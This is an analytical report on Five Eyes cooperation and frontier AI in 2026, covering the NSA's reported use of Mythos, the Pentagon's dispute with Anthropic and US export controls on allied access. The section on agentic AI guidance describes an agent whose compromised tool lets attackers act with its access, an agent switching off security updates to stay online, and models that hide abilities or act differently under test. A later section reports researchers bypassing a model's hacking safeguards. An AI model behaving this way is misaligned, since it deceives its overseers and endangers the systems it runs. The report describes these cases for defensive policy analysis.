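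The alliance's core agencies were closely involved in the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's copy lists each signatory's parent organisation, and the list includes all five signals intelligence agencies. CISA is the only signatory that does not belong to one of them.

The signatories advised companies to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves.

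The signatories did not give evidence for their forecast, name a hostile state, or promise anyone money or access to a model. Ten days earlier, the US government had barred foreign nationals, including allied cyber defenders, from Anthropic's two newest models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The signatories called their partnership "deep and transparent" and did not mention the ban.

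The agencies' technical guidance is more substantial. The NSA founded an AI Security Center in September 2023 to find weaknesses in AI systems, work with industry and selected foreign partners, and keep up with adversaries' methods. In April 2024 the centre released its first guidance, on how to safely run an AI system that somebody else has built. Cyber agencies from all five countries took part (NSA, 2024). The guidance built on two earlier guides that involved many other countries, including Germany, Japan and Singapore, so this kind of work has never been exclusive to the Five Eyes.

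Their most recent subject is AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of just answering questions. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from all five countries wrote together, describes how an attack might work:

1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
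2. Other agents come to rely on its decisions without checking them.
3. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and inherits the agent's access.
4. The attacker rewrites contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal, because a trusted agent carried out every action.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and that agents may behave differently when they are being tested.

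The agencies advise using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data, and never giving them unrestricted access. They acknowledge that AI agents are already used in critical infrastructure and defence, so some of their governments are presumably not following this advice.

All this guidance is voluntary and public. It may help American companies sell AI to cautious customers, but Chinese organizations can read it too. It would be nearly useless for competing with China, and the agencies do not present it as a way to do so.

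### What the five ministers agreed

The Five Country Ministerial has moved closer to the subject of frontier AI in the past two years. In 2024 the home affairs and security ministers worried mainly about criminals and propagandists. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial 2024* (2024) lists disinformation, malware, terrorist content, fake pornography and child abuse material. The ministers promised to keep sharing information about how each government managed these risks.

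In Sydney in August 2026, they turned to the models themselves. They promised to work with industry on access, discussed which characteristics might call for more scrutiny, and compared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis.

According to the communiqué published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, the countries only "discussed" scrutiny of models, though some summaries make this sound like a joint screening system. The ministers did not publish a list of characteristics or set up a body to apply one, and each country had held its own exercise. The promise about access is firmer, but it depends on people who were not at the meeting, because the companies own the models and the US government has shown that it can block their export.

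### Testing by pairs of countries

Governments test frontier models mainly through civilian institutes, with intelligence agencies in a supporting role. In the United States, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force on national security testing in November 2024, with the NSA among its members. In Britain, AISI does the testing. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Anthropic's Mythos model through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). British intelligence agencies therefore appear to get some of their access to frontier AI through a civilian office whose expertise companies value.

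In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she planned to cooperate with "middle powers" and gave as examples France, Germany and Canada, of which only Canada is in the Five Eyes.

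Britain and Australia signed an agreement on AI safety and security on 25 May. Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes three aims:

- to share information about new capabilities, risks and testing methods
- to do joint research on measuring and managing risks
- to support an international network of similar institutes

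Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so Britain will probably do most of the teaching at first. The agreement is a framework for cooperation between two civilian bodies, and the published overview does not mention money, intelligence or a right to use anyone's models. Australia had signed a similar agreement with Canada in March.

Britain's statement with Norway in November is broader. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two governments say they want to explore developing and testing military AI together, through Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI. They also want to cooperate on computing infrastructure. Norway is a NATO ally but not a Five Eyes member, so governments evidently do not start with the countries they share intercepts with when they look for AI partners.

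### Shared data and separate clouds

The Five Eyes countries have always shared data. A CSIS study of British and American intelligence quotes the scholar Jennifer Sims, who described this type of cooperation as subcontracted collection "based on barter". In principle, agencies could also barter for AI, for example by pooling intercepted speech in rare languages to train a translation model. They may already do so, but nobody outside the agencies would know.

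AUKUS, the three-country defence partnership, is the best public example of joint work. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (2026), ministers announced that AUKUS AI software had flown for the first time on an Australian P-8A, a submarine-hunting aircraft. The software speeds up the processing of data from all three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating microphones dropped from the aircraft to detect submarines.

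The three countries had announced that plan in December 2023. Earlier that year, in a trial in England, they flew a mixed swarm of drones, exchanged AI models and retrained some of the models in mid-flight. This sharing goes well beyond joint guidance, but software that recognises a submarine's noise is specialised and has little to do with building a frontier model.

The five countries share computing power much less than data. Several of their agencies keep secret material in classified clouds, which are data centres built by commercial companies and kept off the public internet. In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to build one for American intelligence for $600 million, and in 2020 it brought in four more companies. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that British agencies had also signed a contract with Amazon. Australia followed in 2024 with a deal worth at least A$2 billion over ten years.

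Sharing a supplier should make it easier to exchange files and software, and Australian officials gave this as one of their reasons. But each cloud belongs to one country and falls under its law. No known arrangement lets one government train a model on another's classified chips.

CSIS also found that Britain and the United States had repeatedly promised to develop technology together but kept running into obstacles. Each country has its own rules for vetting staff, approving suppliers and certifying computer systems. CSIS recommended joint "software factories", where British and American teams would write and secure programs that could run on either country's systems. Some of these obstacles may have eased since 2022.

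Joint operations also call for caution because, as CSIS notes, they double the risk of a breach. That risk matters even more for a frontier model's weights, since a thief who copies them once has the whole model.

### Small investors

Intelligence agencies were once important funders of AI. During the Cold War, the CIA helped pay for research on translating Russian by computer. It also helped commission a review, published in 1966, that judged the results slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for machine translation collapsed after the review appeared.

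The CIA invests in technology through In-Q-Tel, a non-profit fund it set up in 1999. In-Q-Tel buys small stakes in start-ups whose products the agencies might use. It backed Keyhole, whose software became Google Earth, and the data-analysis company Palantir, which received about $2 million. The fund has since opened offices in London and Sydney, but it remains an American institution. In 2018, Britain created its own equivalent, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, with up to £85 million in initial funding.

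These funds can matter a lot to a young company, because their money pays for a few engineers and their approval shows other investors that intelligence agencies want the product. Their effect on frontier AI is very small. In-Q-Tel's budget is on the order of $100 million a year, while American companies were due to spend roughly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, thousands of times as much. Neither fund is known to have paid for the training of a frontier model.

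### Demanding customers

Agencies have more influence as buyers, though again not because of how much they spend. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or about 0.03% of that $700 billion.

Intelligence agencies can change the products that AI companies build. In 2024 Microsoft deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence in a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read secret files but could not learn from them, so that it would not reveal one analyst's secrets to another. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov for agencies that handle classified material. Anthropic adapted these models to its government customers' needs, making them less likely to refuse questions about secret documents.

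The NSA's use of Mythos Preview is the best-known case, though the details all come from anonymous sources. Axios cited two such sources when it reported on 19 April 2026 that the NSA was using the model. Anthropic had restricted access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Most of these organisations used it to look for flaws in their own systems. Axios could not find out how the NSA was using it, and its report could not immediately be confirmed, according to Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

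In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt it. A person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* adds that nobody has established whether the engineers help with live operations, and that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

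Reports from two news organisations, both relying on unnamed sources, are decent evidence that the NSA has the model, but much weaker evidence of how the agency uses it. There is a little more evidence on defence. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites an American official who said Mythos had found weaknesses in secret government systems during an authorised test.

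If the reports are right, both sides gain something hard to get elsewhere. The NSA gets people who know how to use the model most effectively, and the company learns how its model performs against the hardest targets. That may help American frontier AI more than any sum In-Q-Tel could invest.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was trying to remove Anthropic's products during the same months. The dispute was over who decides how a customer may use a model.

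Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had ever received, and three days later the department ordered the products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion.

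Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

- *The procurement law for military systems* covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. A federal judge in California ruled in August that Hegseth had used it illegally and to punish Anthropic for speaking out, as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported.
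- *The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's use of it by two votes to one.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law is broader, so the appeals court could side with the Pentagon without contradicting the California judge's reading of the first. But the courts disagreed about motive. The California judge saw retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals judges thought Hegseth had only reacted to the failed negotiations.

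The Pentagon's strongest argument was that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority found the Pentagon's fear reasonable and ruled that the law does not require the supplier to have hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

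The argument has some force, because a commander needs to know what a tool will refuse to do before relying on it. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so the same argument would count against nearly every commercial model. The Pentagon had also given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov once it was installed. That left Anthropic's power to train the model and, in theory, to send updates, which any software supplier has. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would now be a supply chain risk too.

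It also looks odd that the government kept using the product. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says that the NSA's supply was exempt from the ban. Anthropic may have been willing to supply the NSA because breaking into foreign networks is neither autonomous warfare nor surveillance of Americans, so it crosses neither of the company's lines.

President Trump sided with the Pentagon on the wider question. On 5 June 2026 he directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House. Some policy experts saw this as a response to the lawsuit. The directive is presumably his memorandum on military AI, which has the same date. Under it, companies that insist on limits risk losing government business, and agencies may move towards models whose makers care less about how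 people use them. By May the Pentagon had signed major deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

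The other four governments had no part in this, but one American cabinet secretary's decision could still affect them, because a British or Australian contractor that works for the Pentagon may have to stop using Claude in that work.

### Protecting laboratories from spies

The five countries' domestic security services first appeared together in public in October 2023, in California, to warn technology companies about Chinese theft of intellectual property, including AI. A year later they published joint security advice for start-ups on matters such as checking investors and controlling who can see valuable data.

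Catching spies is still each country's own job, and companies often notice a theft first. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, and secretly worked with Chinese start-ups. Google discovered the copying late in 2023. The FBI then searched his home, more than a year after he had taken the first files. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

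Agencies could probably help a frontier laboratory most by protecting it. They know which foreign services are interested in it and how those services work, which no company can easily find out alone. But the agencies can share warnings only with people who have clearances, and many of the best AI researchers are foreign citizens.

### Whether BRICS has a counterpart

BRICS has no known equivalent of the Five Eyes. Its members' security advisers have met regularly since 2009 to talk about terrorism, cyber security and regional conflicts, but BRICS has not published anything comparable to the guidance on AI agents.

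An intelligence alliance among the BRICS states would be surprising. Intelligence services share secrets when they trust the recipient not to misuse them, and India regards China as one of its main espionage threats. In 2020 India signed an agreement with the United States to exchange satellite and mapping data, some of which helps India watch its border with China. The UAE also works closely with American intelligence and has been at odds with Iran, another BRICS member.

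The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation comes somewhat closer to an intelligence alliance. It includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran, and runs a centre in Tashkent where members exchange information about terrorist suspects. But India and Pakistan are unlikely to tell each other much through it, and the centre has no known role in AI.

Cooperation between Russia and China is deeper. In 2015 they agreed not to launch cyber attacks on each other and to share information about threats. In 2019 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China build a system for detecting missile launches, one of the most sensitive military technologies a state has. Yet an internal planning document from Russia's FSB security service, which The New York Times published in 2025, called the Chinese "the enemy" and described Chinese efforts to recruit Russian officials and scientists. A Russian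 agency that wants Chinese AI can download an open-weight model, which is simpler than arranging an intelligence pact.

China's Ministry of State Security performs several of the six roles at home. It regularly warns the public about AI, as its minister, Chen Yixin, did in September. It also protects laboratories, more heavy-handedly than its Western counterparts do. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would give away secrets.

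Chinese law also gives the ministry more compulsory help. Since 2017 it has required organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and since 2021 it has required software makers to report newly discovered security flaws to the government within 48 hours. The ministry runs a national database of such flaws. If Chinese AI gets as good as Mythos at finding flaws, spies could learn about many of them before users can install a fix.

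A Chinese company could hardly have fought the ministry in court as Anthropic fought the Pentagon. But travel limits make it harder for China to recruit and learn from foreigners, and fear of the law gives customers abroad a reason to avoid Chinese cloud services, so the state's greater control over companies does not necessarily make its system better for building AI. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Beijing denied involvement.

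### Secrecy, surveillance and oversight

Critics object to closer ties between intelligence agencies and AI companies mainly because of surveillance. Agencies have long collected more than they can read. CSIS describes the volume of data as too much for any analyst, agency or country to handle alone, and treats it as a problem for AI to help solve. But the shortage of readers also helped protect privacy, and a model that can summarise every intercepted call removes that protection.

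The Pentagon told Anthropic that the company did not need to protect Americans because the law already does. Agencies generally need a court order to wiretap someone in the United States, but the law gives weaker protection to data that anyone can buy. American intelligence agencies have acknowledged buying location records and other personal data from brokers, often without a warrant. An agency could use a model to combine millions of these records into profiles, and its lawyers could plausibly call that a "lawful use".

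Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, observes that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations (George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026)). This should bother both sides of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because Congress will not have voted on the limits whichever side wins. The state will be limited by a company's terms of use if Anthropic wins, and by whatever the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful if the Pentagon wins.

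Sharing between allies makes oversight even harder. Each country's watchdog can examine only its own agencies, so none sees the whole of a joint operation. In 2015 a British tribunal ruled that GCHQ's access to data the NSA had collected had been unlawful for years because the safeguards governing it were secret. Those safeguards became public only because campaigners went to court after the American contractor Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents. The watchdogs meet through the oversight council, but it does not conduct its own investigations.

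The agencies reply that judges, inspectors and legislators can see what the public cannot, and that publishing more would help hostile states. They can also point to greater openness, which Richard Moore, then head of Britain's MI6, promised in 2021 when he said, "To stay secret, we are going to have to become more open". The guidance on AI agents and the public appearances by security chiefs fit that promise, but they cover what other people should do about AI. The five governments publish very little about how their own agencies use it. American oversight has also weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it with too few members to take decisions.

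Secrecy could do the most direct harm when it concerns flaws in software. An agency that discovers a flaw can report it to the maker to be fixed, or keep it secret and use it to spy. The NSA kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to paralyse computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

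The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically reported 91% of the serious flaws it found, and that makers had fixed some of the others before it could tell them. It did not say how long it had used the flaws before reporting them. AI could greatly increase the number of flaws an agency finds. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. An agency that found 10,000 and reported 91% could still be withholding up to 900.

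## Whether allies are assured access to frontier models

Allied agencies can usually use American frontier AI, for example to find flaws in their own software, but no known agreement entitles them to it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the ban made no exception for allies. It therefore covered citizens of the other four Five Eyes countries.

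The department lifted the ban after 18 days. Allied users got Fable 5 back at the same time as Americans, but waited longer for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on access to frontier models before their release. It directs officials to set a classified threshold for hacking ability, and a model above it counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the US government up to 30 days with such a model before any "trusted partners" get it, and officials help to choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order creates no compulsory licence. Chatham House notes that the period was reportedly cut from 90 days after companies lobbied against it.

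On the same day, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use Mythos to defend their systems. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the new partners came from all four of America's Five Eyes allies and from France, Germany, Japan and India. Anthropic clearly did not limit access to the Five Eyes, and it included organisations from India, a BRICS member.

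On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

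On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 companies and institutions. All were American, but the exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Australia's cyber defenders therefore could not use the model, even though an Australian engineer at an approved American company could.

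Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. He reserved the right to bring them back, as Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Suspended for all users | Suspended for all users |
| 26–30 June | Suspended for all users | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

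### What the Five Eyes countries lost and regained

Allies did not lose any access to Fable 5 that Americans kept. With Mythos 5, however, Washington favoured US organisations, and it continued to do so after the legal ban ended. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the end of the controls, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

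Australia is the clearest example. Its security agencies had received Mythos Preview only about two weeks before the ban. Information Age reported that Australians could use Fable 5 again in early July, but that the agencies had not regained Mythos. The agencies may have lost only the chance to upgrade to Mythos 5, because Anthropic said the directive did not affect its other models, which should include Mythos Preview. The Australian Signals Directorate said it remained committed to working with the US government on cyber security.

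Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. By September it had also published findings on Mythos 5's behaviour, so it must have had access to that model at some point. But AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

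Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request concerned models released on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

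A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. The official's statement is consistent with that test if the policy was for Americans to test first.

The White House dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. That test is better evidence of the change than the Telegraph's unsourced report.

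Much less is known about Canada and New Zealand. Canadian users' loss of access became known mainly through a lawsuit. Legion, an American legal technology company, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada could no longer use the models, according to SC Magazine UK.

### Who can use Mythos now

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version is open to "vetted organizations", which apply through a cyber security or life sciences programme. The company does not limit these programmes to Americans. Business customers can also have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through its Claude Security product, even if they are not in the cyber programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

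On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector security teams through GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for American government work (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)). Allied governments have no known equivalent. They may well have access through the vetting programmes, but Anthropic does not name the participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Australian agencies are among them.

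Alliances make no visible difference to who can buy models on general sale. In September, customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy Fable 5.1 like those in any other country on Anthropic's list, according to the Emirati technology site tbreak.

### The American security case

The Commerce Department did not give Anthropic written details of its concern. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials feared that if anyone could do this with a public model, foreign spies could get something close to Mythos.

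Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the concern about those services had a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

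There is a reasonable argument for including allies in a ban on Fable 5. A Chinese agent could open an account in London or Sydney under a false name, and Anthropic could not have told that customer from a genuine one, although the agent could do the same in Ohio. The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, because the Australian Signals Directorate is an identifiable customer that Washington already trusts with intercepted communications.

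British testing gave the American worry some support. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that AISI staff had described weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards on the day it launched. It isn't known whether this influenced the directive, which shut Britain out.

Anthropic disputed that the Amazon researchers had found anything dangerous. It gave the same task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. On that evidence, the ban denied Australia and Canada a capability that China already had. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless requests.

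The September request was meant instead to give the White House time to secure American systems before partners received the new models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The delay makes some sense, because whoever first gets a model that is better at finding software flaws can patch first. But allied governments run much of the same software, and some of their networks hold American secrets, so a long head start for Washington would leave those networks exposed.

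### The objections

Chatham House mainly criticizes the ban for making everyone less safe, including Americans. Foreign AI institutes test models that Americans use too, and allied defenders protect systems that Americans depend on. Shutting them out means less evidence about the models and less trust among allies in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash caused by AI. Chatham House also points out that restricting a model just before its release does not slow development of the next one.

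Critics also object to how Washington decides. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, compares the executive order with the European Union's AI Act. European officials can also demand access to a model, but a published law sets out their powers. The American threshold is classified, so an allied government cannot work out in advance which models it might lose access to.

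The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) and then declined to publish it. American groups on both the left and the right have asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The directive may also have exceeded the department's powers, and the same doubt applies to its later rule on rented chips. BIS, the department's export control bureau, had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.

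Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. It has also promised the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. These promises include nothing for allied governments. The dispute therefore left the US government, but not its allies, with a better claim on Anthropic's models than before.

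### The European Union and the "trusted partners" talks

The EU is a useful comparison because none of its members is in the Five Eyes. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the EU lost it within days because of the ban. The European Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

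The Commission confirmed that the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, had Mythos 5 by 10 September (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). Approved American organisations were by then using Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor Britain's AISI is known to have had. Five Eyes membership had not put Britain a version ahead of the EU. Britain probably did better than the EU on early testing, but AISI's reputation and its contacts in the companies explain that at least as well as the intelligence pact does.

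G7 leaders met in Evian, France, while the ban was in force. Chatham House reports attempts there to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme to give certain countries access to the most advanced AI. According to RUSI, European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but did not discuss the directive or reach any conclusion.

The term "trusted partners" is confusing because it has been used in three ways. In Trump's executive order, it means the organisations that may use a model early. In Lutnick's letter, it meant the American companies and institutions that regained access to Mythos 5. At the G7, it would have meant countries, and only that meaning would assure allies of access.

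A scheme limited to G7 members would not have matched the Five Eyes either, since it would have included the United States, Britain and Canada but excluded Australia and New Zealand. It would have given Italy a stronger claim to American models than Australia, which shares signals intelligence with Washington every day.

### What "timely access" promises

Eight weeks after the ban ended, ministers at the Five Country Ministerial in Sydney committed to work more closely with industry, including on "enabling timely access to frontier models to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security".

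The ministers' commitment concerns cooperation with companies, according to the text from the Australian Department of Home Affairs. They did not define "timely", name a model or say who should have access. The American side did not promise to avoid another cutoff like the one in June or to exempt allies from future export controls, which are the responsibility of the Commerce Department rather than a home affairs or security ministry.

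Six days after the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. That did not break the commitment, which is almost impossible to break because it promises "timely" access without setting a deadline.

Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but they had no confirmation at the time. The request that Politico later reported concerned the models of 22 September, but the American official's remark about "every new frontier model" makes the suspicion more plausible. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", but did not say who had decided that.

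Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey evidently did not think existing arrangements guaranteed access. The day after the Sydney meeting, they recommended that Britain negotiate guaranteed access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts (University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026)).

### How much one episode can show

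The June ban shows that Five Eyes membership did not automatically protect access to a frontier model. American officials could have exempted the other four members, as the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had done for its chip licence requirements.

The published UKUSA text never promised allies access to American companies' products, so the ban does not show that Washington broke a promise to them. Officials also acted in haste, Americans lost access too, and the controls ended in under three weeks, so the ban does not show that officials meant to harm allies.

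The policy is also hard to separate from the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. But OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request, and the September request covered both companies. Three interventions in four months, all later relaxed, suggest that allied access now depends on Washington's decisions about individual models.

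Much of what the agencies share would not show up in any of this. The NSA could run Mythos on a problem that worries the Australian government and pass on the answer, just as it passes on intercepts. Allies would then get some of the benefit without having the model, but they would still rely on the NSA to choose the right problems and share everything it found.

### What allied governments did next

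In August the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to frontier models would mean. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham argued at the United Nations for a leading role for AISI and a single set of global principles for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

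Some of the plans for domestic AI that commentators link to the ban were underway before it. RUSI mentions the European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a proposed law to expand Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure, and a plan by British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Both became public around the time of the ban, but such projects take more than a few days to design. The ban gave their supporters a better argument. In Australia, Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University used the ban to argue for models built around Australian rules and needs.

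Woodward and Rogoyski think it is nearly impossible for Britain to build a competitor to the American laboratories, given how much the United States and China spend. They want Britain to add loss of access to frontier AI to its national risk register and to keep paying for basic cyber security, which they say buys more protection per pound than training a model. As a warning to Washington, they cite Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe paid for partly because the United States might one day have denied it the GPS signal.

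An allied government could keep an open-weight model in reserve, but the best ones are Chinese. If Washington restricted those models at home and asked its allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply and their fallback.

Woodward and Rogoyski would therefore prefer frontier models to run in Britain, out of reach of what they call a "foreign kill switch". An American company would have to agree to install its model there, and would probably need the Commerce Department's permission to export it.

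## State investment in AI by the United States and its allies

The US government spends about $4 billion a year on AI research. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. Neither figure measures spending on frontier AI exactly, because the companies' total includes warehouses and the government's omits AI that the Pentagon buys outside its research budget, but correcting for this would not close the gap between them.

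Much bigger figures for government investment circulate, because people use the term for eight different things:

- *Research spending*: grants and contracts for scientists.
- *Chip subsidies*: grants to companies that build chip factories.
- *Equity stakes*: the state gets shares, which may rise or fall in value.
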